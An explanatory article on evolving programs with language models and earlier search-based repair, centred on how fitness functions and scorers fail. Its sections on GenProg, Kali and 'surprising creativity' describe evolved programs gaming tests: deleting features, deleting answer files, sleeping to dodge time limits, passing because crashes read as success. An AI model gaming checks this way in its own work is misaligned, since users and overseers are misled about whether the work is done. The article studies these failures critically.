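# Evolving programs with language models: fitness functions and how they fail

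## What does it mean to evolve a program, and what is its fitness?

LLM evolutionary search improves computer programs by repeated trial and selection. A large language model (LLM), a system that learns from text and code and can write both, produces altered versions of a program. A second program runs each version and scores it, often on speed. The best-scoring versions become the starting points for the next alterations, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for thousands of rounds. Two Google DeepMind systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, established the method. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists uses that range from mathematical constructions to compilers and the low-level routines that graphics chips run.

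Programmers were evolving code for decades before language models could write it. Most of the vocabulary comes from that older work, which borrowed it from biology. The terms need some care, because the evolutionary loop raises a score and a person chose what that score measures.

### The loop

Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection has a simple skeleton. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin set it out in 1970 as three principles. Individuals in a population differ from one another. The differences affect how well they survive and reproduce. And offspring take after their parents in this respect, so whatever helped the parents turns up more often in the next generation. Darwin's own example was a wolf with long legs, which catches more prey, starves less often and leaves more cubs with long legs. The usual short names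 are variation, selection and inheritance, and a stock of computer programs can have all of them:

1. Start from a program that works, however badly.
2. Pick one or more stored programs and write altered copies of them.
3. Run each copy and score it.
4. Keep some of the copies and discard the rest.
5. Go back to step 2 until the time or the money runs out.

A candidate is a version of the program that the search may keep or discard, like an individual in biology. The stored candidates make up the population, or archive. When the search picks a candidate to alter, that candidate is the parent and the altered copy is its child. The child inherits whatever the edit leaves unchanged. If the model instead wrote a new program from the task description each time, the programs would still vary and the best one could still be kept, but new programs would inherit nothing from earlier ones.

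An evolutionary search can apply selection when keeping candidates, when copying them, or at both stages. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that selects almost entirely at the copying stage. Its candidates are coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading, editing and running code. The system archives any new agent that compiles and can still edit a codebase, however well or badly it performs. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score on a set of programming tasks and falls with the number of children it already has, but never reaches zero. Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep mediocre agents available in case one led to a better one.

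Most candidates still don't lead to the best final program of their run. Pelleriti and colleagues traced the best final program of each of 121 runs, each 100 rounds long, back to its starting program. The median chain was 6 steps long on mathematical problems and 4 on competitive programming problems.

Selection pressure is the tendency of the rules for keeping and copying candidates to shift the population towards certain properties. If fast candidates become parents more often than slow ones, there is selection pressure towards speed. There is no selection pressure towards a property that the rules don't take into account, unless that property tends to occur alongside one that they favour.

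### What an individual can be

The size of an individual varies widely between systems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that FunSearch evolves a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines, while its successor AlphaEvolve evolves a whole file of up to several hundred lines. In genetic improvement, the older practice of automatically editing existing software to make it faster, smaller or more correct, the individual is often a patch. A patch is a list of edits that has no effect until it is applied to the original program.

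An individual can be as large as a complete version of a codebase. Each agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine is a code repository, the full set of files that make up a software project, plus a language model that stays fixed throughout. The archive begins with one such repository and gains at most one per round over 80 rounds. A population of codebases is therefore a collection of saved copies of one project. Each copy has a score, and each one after the first differs from its parent by some edit. The copies stay in storage until the search picks one. Version-control software keeps a similar collection, storing a snapshot, called a commit, whenever a programmer records a change. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), the archive is every commit that the search has made, although only one file in each commit counts as the evolving candidate.

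People have started to apply program evolution to working software. *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (2026) presents Darwin, a system in which tens to hundreds of coding agents edit a repository-sized codebase to improve a measurable objective. The paper proposes running such a search permanently, alongside the automated testing and release that software teams already have.

The evolved program need not be the thing anyone wants. Georgiev and colleagues wanted mathematical objects, such as a network with as many links as possible and no triangles. For most problems, they evolved programs that *search* for such an object rather than programs that print one directly. Each program runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. One slow, expensive call to the language model therefore sets off a large amount of cheap computation.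 The mathematicians keep the object and may have little use for the program afterwards.

### Goal, fitness function and scorer

People use "fitness" loosely for three things that don't always match. The goal is what somebody actually wants, such as a sorting routine that is quick and correct on every list. The fitness function is the rule that turns a candidate's measured behaviour into the score used for selection, such as "reject anything that fails a test, and rank the rest by running time". The scorer is the program that carries out the rule. It runs the candidate on the tests, checks the answers, measures the running time and reports a number. Like any software, the scorer has bugs, so the number it reports may not be the score the rule specifies.

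The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Georgiev and colleagues call the evaluator, a piece of code, the "fitness function", which merges the rule with the program that applies it. *AgenticEvolve* separates the two more in the instructions it gives its language model, where an evaluator returns several measurements and a separate setting specifies the fitness. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (2026), a catalogue of research agents, records each agent's unit of work, the signal used to compare candidates, and the judge that accepts or refuses them. These roughly correspond to individual, fitness function and scorer. Its list of signals shows that fitness need not be one number. Some systems rank by a single number, and some allow a margin of tolerance on secondary quantities. Others keep several numbers separate, or only judge which of two candidates is better.

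*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) explains that a user of AlphaEvolve supplies a problem statement in ordinary language, an initial program and an evaluation function that the system cannot modify. The problem statement goes into the prompt, so it can steer variation by influencing what the model writes. It does not affect the score a finished candidate gets, so selection depends only on the evaluation function.

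The same goal can also be expressed by many fitness functions, and some work much better than others. One problem Georgiev and colleagues worked on was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. The obvious score is the number of touching cylinders. They instead used a score based on the distances between cylinders, and report that the search was faster and succeeded more often. The count probably works less well because it gives no credit for near misses. Most small edits leave it unchanged, so selection can't favor the ones that bring the cylinders closer to touching.

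This can go wrong in two ways. A candidate can satisfy the fitness function but miss the goal because the rule left something out, or the scorer can produce a number that the rule, properly applied, would not have given. Bäuerle and colleagues mention candidates that returned an unexpected type of data and got a high score because the evaluation function mishandled it.

### A slow sorting function, two rounds

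Suppose a shop wants to sort its list of prices, all whole numbers of pence from 1 to 5,000. (The example and its timings are invented.) The existing function uses bubble sort, a slow method that repeatedly goes through the list, swapping neighbours that are out of order.

The scorer has five tests: an empty list, a list with one price, and three long lists. The long lists contain the numbers from 1 to 5,000 in order, in reverse, and shuffled. The fitness function rejects any candidate that fails a test. For a candidate *c* that passes all five, fitness is *f*(*c*) = −*t*(*c*), where *t* is the total time in milliseconds, so less time means higher fitness. In each round the model writes three variants of the current best program, and the best of the four becomes the next parent.

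| Round | Candidate | Method | Tests passed | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Original | Bubble sort | 5 of 5 | 3,100 ms | First parent |
| 1 | A | Bubble sort that stops once a sweep makes no swaps | 5 of 5 | 2,100 ms | Out |
| 1 | B | Merge sort: split the list, sort the halves, merge them | 5 of 5 | 40 ms | Next parent |
| 1 | C | Hand the list back untouched | 3 of 5 | 1 ms | Out |
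| 2 | D | Merge sort with a quicker method for short pieces | 5 of 5 | 33 ms | Out |
| 2 | E | Count how often each price occurs, then write the prices out in order | 5 of 5 | 3 ms | Out |
| 2 | F | Tick each price that occurs, then write the ticked prices out in order | 5 of 5 | 2 ms | Next parent |

Round 1 goes as intended. Candidate C is the fastest program but does nothing, so it fails the tests. Candidate B is a real improvement, about 78 times faster than the original.

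Candidate F, the winner of round 2, has a bug. It keeps a box for every possible price and ticks the box when it meets that price. If two items both cost 250 pence, F ticks the same box twice but writes 250 only once, so an entry vanishes from the list. Candidate E keeps a count instead of a tick, so it handles repeated prices correctly, but it takes one millisecond longer. No test list contains the same price twice, so the bug doesn't affect F's score, and F wins because it is faster.

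The scorer and the selection step both worked correctly. F meets the fitness function exactly as written, but that function differs from what the shop wanted. Inheritance then makes the problem worse, because every variant in round 3 starts from code that drops repeated prices. If the model repaired the fault by restoring the counts, the repaired program would take about 3 milliseconds, score worse than its 2-millisecond parent, and be discarded. Somebody has to add a test with a repeated price before the loop can favour the repair.

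### Breeding is the closer comparison

Biologists define fitness differently, in terms of offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* cites C. H. Waddington, for whom the fittest individuals were those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation", gametes being eggs and sperm. An old objection is that if "fitter" just means "leaves more offspring", then the claim that the fittest leave more offspring is true by definition and explains nothing. Many philosophers reply that fitness is a tendency to leave more offspring. An organism can have that tendency and still leave few offspring through bad luck, just as a fragile glass may never break. Whether anyone can state that tendency precisely is still in dispute.

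Program search works in the opposite order. A person writes a rule that scores each program, and the search then allocates offspring according to the score. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent with many children becomes less likely to have another, which would make little sense if fitness meant the number of children. This notion of fitness also isn't circular, because it makes sense to ask whether a candidate deserves descendants, and candidate F, for example, does not.

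Darwin used the breeding of dogs, pigeons and cattle as an analogy for natural selection, but evolving programs is literally a form of breeding, because a person chooses what to select for. A dairy farmer can rank cows by litres of milk and breed from the top few. A farmer who cares about several traits can give each one a weight, add up the weighted values and breed from the cows with the highest totals. That sum is in effect a fitness function. If the farmer selects only for milk, nothing directly selects for sound legs or a calm temper.

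An AlphaEvolve run can last for days and produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. Unlike breeders, who look at their animals, users won't read most of these programs. They make much of the correction between runs. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, and describe a cycle in which users looked at the results, worked out what they had failed to specify, and changed the experiment. They found that experts don't fully know how to state their objective at the outset, which suggests that a first fitness function usually needs revision.

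A fitness function therefore nearly always rewards a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use scores on coding benchmarks, and they openly assume that an agent with a higher score is better at coding, and hence better at modifying itself. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it. In the shop's case, the measure was time on five tests and the goal was a fast sort that loses nothing. The measure stopped tracking the goal in the second round.

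## How were programs evolved before language models, and what did their fitness functions reward?

A short paper by Harman and Jones (2001), *Search-based software engineering*, gave the field its name. They claimed that this new field was emerging and that software engineering was ideal for metaheuristic search. Metaheuristics are general-purpose methods for finding good answers when there are too many possibilities to check one by one. Other researchers had already used them on particular software problems, but Harman and Jones proposed them for the whole discipline.

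A later tutorial, Harman, McMinn and colleagues' *Search Based Software Engineering*, adopts that paper's two requirements for getting started: a representation and a fitness function. Suppose a team wants the smallest set of tests that still exercises every branch of a program (each route it can take at an `if`). A candidate can be a row of ones and zeros, with one digit per existing test and 1 meaning "keep this test". Flipping a digit gives a slightly different candidate. The search needs no information about testing beyond this representation and a fitness function, which can count the branches that the kept tests reach and subtract a little for each test kept.

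With those two things in place, the engineer can use an existing search method with little modification. Hill climbing starts from one candidate, looks at its neighbours, and moves whenever it finds a better one. It stops when no neighbour is better, even if a much better candidate exists further away. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape such dead ends. If the new candidate is worse by δ, the probability of accepting it is e^(−δ/t), where t is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. A candidate that is worse by 1 has a 37% chance of acceptance at t = 1 and a less than 1% chance at t = 0.2. Genetic algorithms keep a population of candidates, combine pairs of parents, and then make small random changes to the children.

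Software suits evolutionary search unusually well because each candidate program can be run and scored directly. An engineer optimising a physical machine normally has to score a simulation, since building every design would cost too much. Harman and colleagues add that teams often already have a metric they can turn into a fitness function with very little effort. Goodhart's law is a particular risk with these metrics, though, because they were designed for people to read rather than for a search to optimise.

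### A fitness function with a slope

Test generation produced one of the field's best fitness functions. A tester wants an input that makes the program enter a particular branch, say the code behind `if (x == 100)`. If x can be any 32-bit integer, a random guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of working. The odds can be poor even when the range is small. *Search-based Software Test Data Generation* (McMinn, 2004) considers a program that classifies triangles by their side lengths. If each side is a random whole number from 1 to 100, the chance of getting an equilateral triangle is 1 in 10,000.

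If a program runs a branch only when `x == 100`, a fitness function that only records whether an input reached the branch doesn't help the search, because 10 and 90 get the same score. Branch distance measures how far the condition was from being true, which here is |x − 100|. An input of 10 has a distance of 90, and an input of 90 has a distance of 10. The search favors lower distances, so it prefers 90 to 10.

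In 1990, Bogdan Korel defined such distances for each type of comparison. For a condition *a* > *b*, the distance is *b* − *a*, which is negative when *a* is larger. Later work covered compound conditions by adding the two distances for "A and B" and taking the smaller one for "A or B". Korel's search changes one input variable at a time. For example, starting from x = 10, it tries 9, which increases the distance, and 11, which reduces it. It then takes larger steps upwards as long as the distance keeps falling.

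A run must pass several conditions to reach most interesting branches, and the branch distance at the last condition is undefined until a run gets that far. In *It Really Does Matter How You Normalise the Branch Distance*, Arcuri describes the common solution, a fitness function that combines the approach level with the branch distance. The approach level counts how many conditions away from the target the run turned off. The branch distance is measured at the condition where the run turned off, and is often rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 so that it can't outweigh the approach level.

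Suppose reaching the target requires *a* = *b* and then *b* = *c*, and the rescaling turns a distance *d* into *d*/(*d* + 1). The input (5, 6, 6) misses the first condition by 1 and scores 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. The input (5, 5, 9) meets the first condition, misses the second by 4 and scores 0 + 4/5 = 0.8. The search ranks the second input higher, although it misses its condition by more.

A search can get stuck even when the fitness function gives it a good gradient. McMinn gives an example in which the target needs *a* = *b*, *b* = *c* and *c* < 0, and the search starts from (10, 10, 10). All three numbers have to go below zero together, but Korel's method changes one at a time and rejects any change that breaks a condition already satisfied.

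Ordinary programming habits can also prevent a fitness function from distinguishing near misses from far ones. *Encoding the Certainty of Boolean Variables to Improve the Guidance* (Vogl, Schweikl and Fraser, 2021) gives the example of a branch that runs only if a list is empty. If the program compares the list's size with zero directly, a list of ten items is further from the target than a list of two. If the program calls a function that returns only true or false, both lists are at distance 1. Vogl and colleagues replaced these true-or-false values with numbers that record how close each value was to flipping. The search then succeeded more often on the affected branches, but the overall gain in coverage was minimal because those branches were much rarer than expected.

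Branch distance is also hard to cheat. It is calculated from an actual run of the program, so a distance of zero for `x == 100` means that x was 100. An input can't get a perfect score and still miss the branch. However, reaching every branch is only a proxy for finding bugs.

### Repairing bugs by rearranging code

GenProg moved the search from a program's inputs to its text. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, in *GenProg*, describe a system that takes a C program with a known bug and a set of tests. The negative test fails because of the bug. The positive tests pass, and they stand for behaviour that the repair has to preserve. GenProg then works as follows:

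1. It locates the fault, roughly, by recording which statements each test executes. A statement that only the negative test reaches gets a weight of 1. If a positive test reaches it as well, the weight drops to 0.01, or to 0 in an alternative setting. GenProg never edits a statement that the negative test doesn't reach.
2. It edits statements at random, favouring those with high weights. An edit deletes a statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps two statements. The copied statement can come from anywhere in the program.
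3. It crosses pairs of variants by exchanging everything after a random cut-off point in their lists of editable statements.
4. It compiles each variant, runs the tests and computes a fitness.
5. It discards the variants with zero fitness, picks parents from the rest with a bias towards high scores, and repeats. In the experiments the population held 40 variants and each search lasted at most 10 generations.
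6. Once a variant passes every test, GenProg strips out each change that makes no difference to the test results.

GenProg repairs a program using only code the program already contains. Le Goues and colleagues reasoned that a program with a mistake in one place probably does the same sort of thing correctly somewhere else. Their example is nullhttpd, a small web server that did not check the length a visitor declared for the data in a POST request, which sends data to a server. An attacker could declare a negative length to overflow a block of memory and run code on the machine. Another function in nullhttpd already processed POST data safely, and the evolved five-line repair sent the requests there instead. The human developers added a length check to the faulty function.

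The fitness of a program *P* is a weighted count of the tests it passes:

*f*(*P*) = *W*pos × (positive tests passed) + *W*neg × (negative tests passed)

Le Goues and colleagues set *W*pos to 1 and *W*neg to 10, and gave any variant that didn't compile a fitness of 0. The nullhttpd run had six positive tests and one negative test. Assume, for the arithmetic, that exactly one of the positive tests sends a POST request:

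| Variant | Positive tests passed | Negative tests passed | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original server | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Server with POST switched off | 5 | 1 | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| Server with the bug repaired | 6 | 1 | 6 + 10 = 16 |

A server that can't process POST requests scores far above the original and one point below a proper repair, because it fails only the POST test. Without that test, five positive tests remain, this server gets the full 15 points, and the search stops. Le Goues and colleagues reported that GenProg produced a "repair" that disabled POST when they left out the POST test, and kept the function when they put the test back.

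The formula also gives the search very little guidance toward a repair. There is usually only one negative test, so a variant gets either all ten points for fixing the bug or none. A variant one edit short of a repair may score the same as one nowhere near it. This is the same problem as `x == 100`, but without branch distance to guide the search. GenProg's developers noticed this early and experimented with extra credit for variants that restored certain conditions inside the program, such as a variable never being zero, even if the test still failed.

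GenProg did well at finding repairs that passed the tests. Le Goues and colleagues ran it 100 times on each of 16 programs, which together held 1.25 million lines of code. It found a variant that passed all the tests in 77% of the runs, and a successful search took about six minutes on average. Because passing the tests might not be enough, they also checked the repairs to three web programs on inputs that the search hadn't used. Each repaired program handled 100,000 randomly generated requests without any new failures. The repairs also stopped ten variations on each original attack, so they did more than block one specific malicious input.

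One of those three repairs did remove a feature. PHP, a language many websites run on, had a bug in the code that replaces a single character in a piece of text, and GenProg disabled that kind of replacement. Le Goues and colleagues tested the repair on a room-booking website that used the replacement function 28 times in its code, and the site served almost as many requests correctly as before. Many of those uses were on rarely executed paths. They considered disabling a feature a legitimate response to a security hole, much like running a system in "safe mode", but warned that it could do harm elsewhere.

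### Making a DNA aligner faster

Genetic improvement uses similar edits for other purposes, most often to make programs faster. In its best-known early result, Langdon and Harman (2015, *Optimizing Existing Software with Genetic Programming*) evolved patches for Bowtie2, a C++ program of about 50,000 lines that works out where short fragments of DNA belong in a reference genome. The patches deleted, replaced or inserted lines, and every new line was copied from Bowtie2 itself.

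The fitness function scored each patched version of Bowtie2 on two measures: how many program steps it executed, rather than how many seconds it took, and how well the positions it found matched the DNA fragments, according to a standard alignment score. A version that finished quickly by aligning fragments badly would therefore score poorly on the second measure. The evolved Bowtie2 ran 70 times faster on average, and its alignments were slightly better than the original's.

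That factor of 70 applies to short DNA sequences from one institute's scanner, which the 1000 Genomes Project had released. *Performance of Genetic Programming Optimised Bowtie2 on Genome Comparison and Analytic Testing (GCAT) Benchmarks* (Langdon, 2015) later tested the evolved program on a public set of synthetic benchmarks. It ran up to 45% faster than the original, but its accuracy fell by 0.2% at best and by 2.5% on longer sequences.

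Langdon and Harman's search adapted Bowtie2, which was written for general use, to the needs of one user. The fitness function didn't reward staying fast or accurate on other data, and most of the speed-up didn't carry over. The specialised program may still suit a laboratory that processes millions of sequences from the same type of scanner. But quoting the 70-fold speed-up without naming the data set makes the evolved program sound much better than it is.

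### What passing the tests rewarded

In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that, in a much larger trial, it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each. The developers of two related systems reported similar success. RSRepair, which tried GenProg's kind of edit at random with no evolution, repaired all 24 bugs its developers tried it on. AE, which tried to avoid testing equivalent patches twice, repaired 54 of the same 105 bugs.

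In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues checked these claims by applying the published patches and rerunning the programs. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output for every input in the test suite. They called it correct if it removed the defect, which they judged by studying each plausible patch in context. For every incorrect patch, they had a test that exposed the fault. The table counts defects rather than patches because the systems often produced several patches for one defect. The last row shows a system that Qi and colleagues built for comparison.

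| System | Defects attempted | Reported as repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

The drop from 55 to 18 came from faults in the scorers. These systems accept only patches that pass the tests, yet 304 of GenProg's 414 published patches gave a wrong output on at least one test input. For libtiff, an image-handling library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, so a patched tool could write a corrupt image and still pass if it exited normally. Qi and colleagues believed these scripts came from libtiff's own developers, who presumably had never needed stricter ones.

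The script that ran the PHP tests was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version of PHP. A patch that damaged PHP could therefore crash the script. When that happened, the part of the exit code that GenProg checked was zero, which GenProg counted as success. Of the 28 PHP defects that GenProg had supposedly repaired, only 5 had a patch that actually passed the tests.

Most of the remaining patches would still have been incorrect if the scorers had been repaired. Only 5 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches were correct. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 were equivalent to a single deletion or a single early exit from a function or the program. The same was true of 37 of RSRepair's 44 plausible patches and 22 of AE's 27. Some of these edits looked complicated, but their effect was to remove functionality.

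Deleting code so often passes the tests because a typical test suite has one test that triggers the bug and no other test of the feature that contains it. Removing the feature removes the failure without making any other test fail. One libtiff defect, for example, was a badly written check against integer overflow, which happens when a number becomes too big for the space reserved for it. The suite had a test in which the check fired when it shouldn't, but no test in which it needed to fire. The patches deleted the check and so reopened an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code. A patch for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

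Kali, which was based on this observation, can only remove functionality: it deletes a statement or a block, forces an `if` to always take the same branch, or makes a function return early. It tries a short list of possible patches in a fixed order, with no population or evolution, and stops at the first one that passes the tests. The list never exceeded 1,700 patches for these defects. Kali still found correct patches for 3 defects and plausible ones for 27, at least as many as each of the systems in the table. The comparison with GenProg and AE is hard to dismiss, but the one with RSRepair is a little unfair, since RSRepair attempted only 24 defects and Qi and colleagues looked at no more than its first five patches for each.

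Deleting code is sometimes the correct repair. For two of the defects that the systems repaired correctly, the human developers had also fixed the program simply by deleting an `if` statement. Even a wrong deletion can help a programmer, because it often shows which line or function needs work. Qi and colleagues thought this was the best use for Kali, and they did not recommend any of the four systems for producing finished repairs.

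Qi and colleagues checked whether better tests would lead GenProg to better patches. They corrected the scorers, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran GenProg on each defect for which it had produced a bad patch. It found 13 new patches, for two defects, and all of them were wrong. After they added two more tests to rule those out, GenProg found no patches.

The stronger fitness function eliminated the false successes but produced no true ones, partly because GenProg's edits often could not express a correct patch. SPR, a newer system by two of the same researchers, could in principle express a correct patch for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could do so for only 3 of those 20. Qi and colleagues also cite a study of more than 7,000 changes that human programmers made to six open-source projects. Only 3% to 17% of the changes could have been built entirely from lines already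 in the program, so GenProg's assumption that the fix is already somewhere in the code holds less often than the nullhttpd example suggests.

The other likely reason is the flat fitness function, because a genetic search with no slope to follow can become a random one. RSRepair's developers reported that their purely random search found patches in fewer attempts than GenProg did. That comparison used the same faulty scorers, so it is better evidence about finding patches that pass than about finding good ones.

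### Independent tests and stranger repairs

Smith, Barr, Le Goues and Brun (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, tested GenProg and another repair tool, TrpAutoRepair, on small, buggy C programs that students had written for an introductory course. Each assignment had two test suites. The instructor wrote one, and a program generated the other from a model solution. The tools used one suite to find a patch, and the researchers then ran the patched program on the other. The second suite served as a held-out test, so no human had to judge whether a patch was right.

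The patches generally overfitted. They passed every test that had guided the search but were unlikely to raise the program's pass rate on independent tests. When a student's program was already nearly right, a patch was as likely to break an independent test as to fix one. Test suites that covered more of the program led to better patches. *Repairing Programs with Semantic Code Search* (Ke, Stolee and colleagues, 2015) found that similar student programs passed 68.7% of independent tests on average after GenProg repaired them. Repairs by the paper's own tool, which borrowed code from a large collection of human-written programs, passed 97.3%.

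This seems to conflict with the result of Qi and colleagues, who got no patches at all with better tests. Much of the difference comes from the programs being repaired. A homework exercise is short, and a correct fix may well be a rearrangement of existing lines, so a stricter test suite can steer the search towards a good patch. In a large program like PHP, GenProg's search space usually contained no good patch.

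*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers whose evolutionary systems surprised them, including several about automatic bug repair. In one, GenProg had to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked that the output was in order but not that it still contained the original items, so the evolved program passed by always returning an empty list, which counts as sorted.

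In another case the scorer compared each program's output with a file containing the right answer. One candidate deleted the answer files when it ran, and the scorer treated a missing file as a perfect match, so the whole population received perfect scores although the programs were still broken. In a third case the researchers limited the processor time a program could use, and evolution produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses no processor time.

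These stories show that such failures can happen, but not how often, because researchers remember the funny ones and nobody recorded how many uneventful runs went with them. The counts from Qi and colleagues are better evidence of frequency. The typical failure in those counts is much duller than the stories suggest, a deleted line in a feature that nobody had tested.

### How repair researchers responded

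Some of GenProg's developers took part in the criticism. Claire Le Goues, the lead author of the GenProg paper, also co-wrote the overfitting study. Westley Weimer, another developer, commented on a draft of Qi and colleagues' Kali paper. The GenProg group had also published its patches, tests and scoring code, without which nobody could have done the recheck. Qi and colleagues had repeatedly asked for the patches of PAR, another well-known system, but never obtained them.

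The best defence of the older systems is that they did no worse than novice programmers. Smith and colleagues tested the novices' own fixes in the same way and found that they overfitted too. This defence is much weaker for large programs, where the alternative to GenProg is an experienced developer. In the benchmark of 105 defects, the developers' patches were typically correct, and they usually changed or added logic where GenProg removed it.

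An earlier study seemed to show that people could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as human ones and with less effort. Qi and colleagues suggested that this was because a patch that deletes a line leaves less code to understand. The participants had answered questions about how the patched code worked, but there was no sign that anyone had asked them whether it was correct.

Fan Long and Martin Rinard, who co-wrote the Kali paper, were also not neutral, since they were building competing repair systems at the time. In the abstract of a 2025 talk about the paper, Qi and colleagues say that they first intended to present a new repair algorithm, and that reviewers' comments turned the work into a study of correctness. By their own analysis, 36 of the benchmark's 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what a program did, so there was nothing to repair. But GenProg's developers had chosen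 the benchmark, and a separate group soon got similar results on other programs. That group ran GenProg, Kali and a third system on 224 bugs in Java programs, examined 42 of the plausible patches by hand, and found only 8 that were clearly correct.

Researchers did change how they evaluate repairs. The 2025 talk marked an award for the most influential paper from its conference, and its abstract credits the work with "reshaping evaluation norms". That is a self-assessment, but the work's vocabulary certainly spread. Papers on program repair now commonly report plausible and correct patches separately, where earlier papers gave only the number of bugs fixed. Researchers usually judge correctness by comparing a patch with the developer's own fix or by running tests that the search never saw. The scorers took longer to improve. When the Kali paper went to press, the benchmark's maintainers had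 fixed the crash problem in the PHP tests, but the patched PHP still ran the tests that scored it, and the libtiff scripts still checked only exit codes.

Comparing patches by hand is too slow to guide a search through thousands of candidates, though it can be used to evaluate a system afterward. Some researchers therefore looked for a second signal to use alongside the tests. Long and Rinard trained Prophet on a large database of changes that human programmers had made to open-source projects. Prophet still required a patch to pass the tests, but it first tried the patches that most resembled successful human ones. It produced correct patches for 14 of the 105 defects, compared with 2 for GenProg.

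## How does evolutionary search with a language model work?

LLM evolutionary search keeps GenProg's loop of editing, scoring and selecting programs, but a language model writes the edits. A candidate can therefore include code that appears nowhere in the original program, whereas GenProg could only delete, copy and swap statements already there. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, present the use of a language model as an advantage over older evolutionary methods, which needed hand-designed rules for altering programs.

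AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch (2023), evolves a single Python function inside a fixed, human-written program. One of its tasks was online bin packing, where items of different sizes arrive one at a time, each must be placed in a bin immediately, and the goal is to use as few bins as possible. The evolved function scores every bin that has enough room, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. FunSearch found a new rule for this task and new constructions in combinatorics. It used millions of samples from a small language model, and Novikov and colleagues report that larger models didn't help. The prompts contained little besides earlier programs, and scoring a program could take at most 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, works better with stronger models, and can spend hours scoring one candidate on many machines.

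### One iteration of AlphaEvolve

Before a run, the user puts special comments around the parts of the starting program that AlphaEvolve may change. The code outside these comments stays fixed and connects the evolved parts to the scorer. The starting program must run, but it can be crude, with functions that always return the same number. The scorer is usually a Python function that returns one or more numbers, where higher is better.

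Novikov and colleagues illustrate the loop with a program that trains a neural network to recognise images. AlphaEvolve first draws a parent program and a few others, called inspirations, from its database. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and instructions for proposing a change. Here, the parent has an average score of 0.624 and an inspiration has 0.513. Users can add background material such as equations or research papers. They can also let the language model suggest instructions for future prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves these instructions in a separate database.

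The model's reply contains a short explanation and a list of edits. Each edit quotes part of the parent's code exactly and gives its replacement. In the illustration, the explanation is that the network is too simple. The edits increase its layer blocks from three to six and switch to a training method that discourages large weights. AlphaEvolve produces the child by replacing each quoted part with the new code. If the evolving code is very short, the user can have the model rewrite all of it instead.

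The original AlphaEvolve split this writing between two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and produced many candidates, while the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer but better ones.

Scoring a program can take far more computing than writing it. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate, so AlphaEvolve can score candidates in stages to avoid wasting that time on weak ones. A candidate first runs on a small scale, which catches crashes and obvious faults. It then goes through increasingly difficult sets of tests, reaching each set only if it did well enough on all the earlier ones. The drawback is that a program that does poorly on the easy tests never reaches the hard ones, even if it would have done well there. Users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to compute, such as simplicity, and either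 add the grade to the other scores or use it to reject candidates.

AlphaEvolve then stores the child with its scores and its output, and the child can become a parent or an inspiration in later iterations. Many iterations run at the same time, so the model often starts on a new candidate before the latest scores are in. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how working on several candidates at once affects time and score in a similar system, EvoTrias, on a signal-filtering task. Working on four candidates at once took 74% less time than working on one, with almost no loss of score. Working on eight took 85% less time but lowered the score by 0.031, where EvoTrias typically scores about 0.73.

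Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by switching them off one at a time on a matrix multiplication problem. The results got worse when they used only a small model, left out the background material, stopped evolving the instructions, or let AlphaEvolve change only one function instead of the whole file. The results also got worse when every prompt contained the original program instead of an evolved one.

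### Islands and MAP-Elites

If a search always chose the best program as the parent, almost every stored program would soon descend from it. The search could then get stuck, as hill climbing does, with no dissimilar program to go back to. AlphaEvolve's database draws on two older methods of keeping programs varied, islands and MAP-Elites. Novikov and colleagues say little about how it combines them, but the developers of open systems have described both methods in detail.

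An island is a subpopulation that evolves separately from the others. Because parents and inspirations normally come from the same island, a strong program on one island can't crowd out weaker programs on another, which gives the weaker programs time to improve. Occasionally, the islands exchange some of their best programs. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) limits this exchange to keep the islands different. A program can leave its original island only once, and the best program on an island never leaves. In *AgenticEvolve*, the islands form a ring, and each one periodically receives a list of the best programs from its two neighbours.

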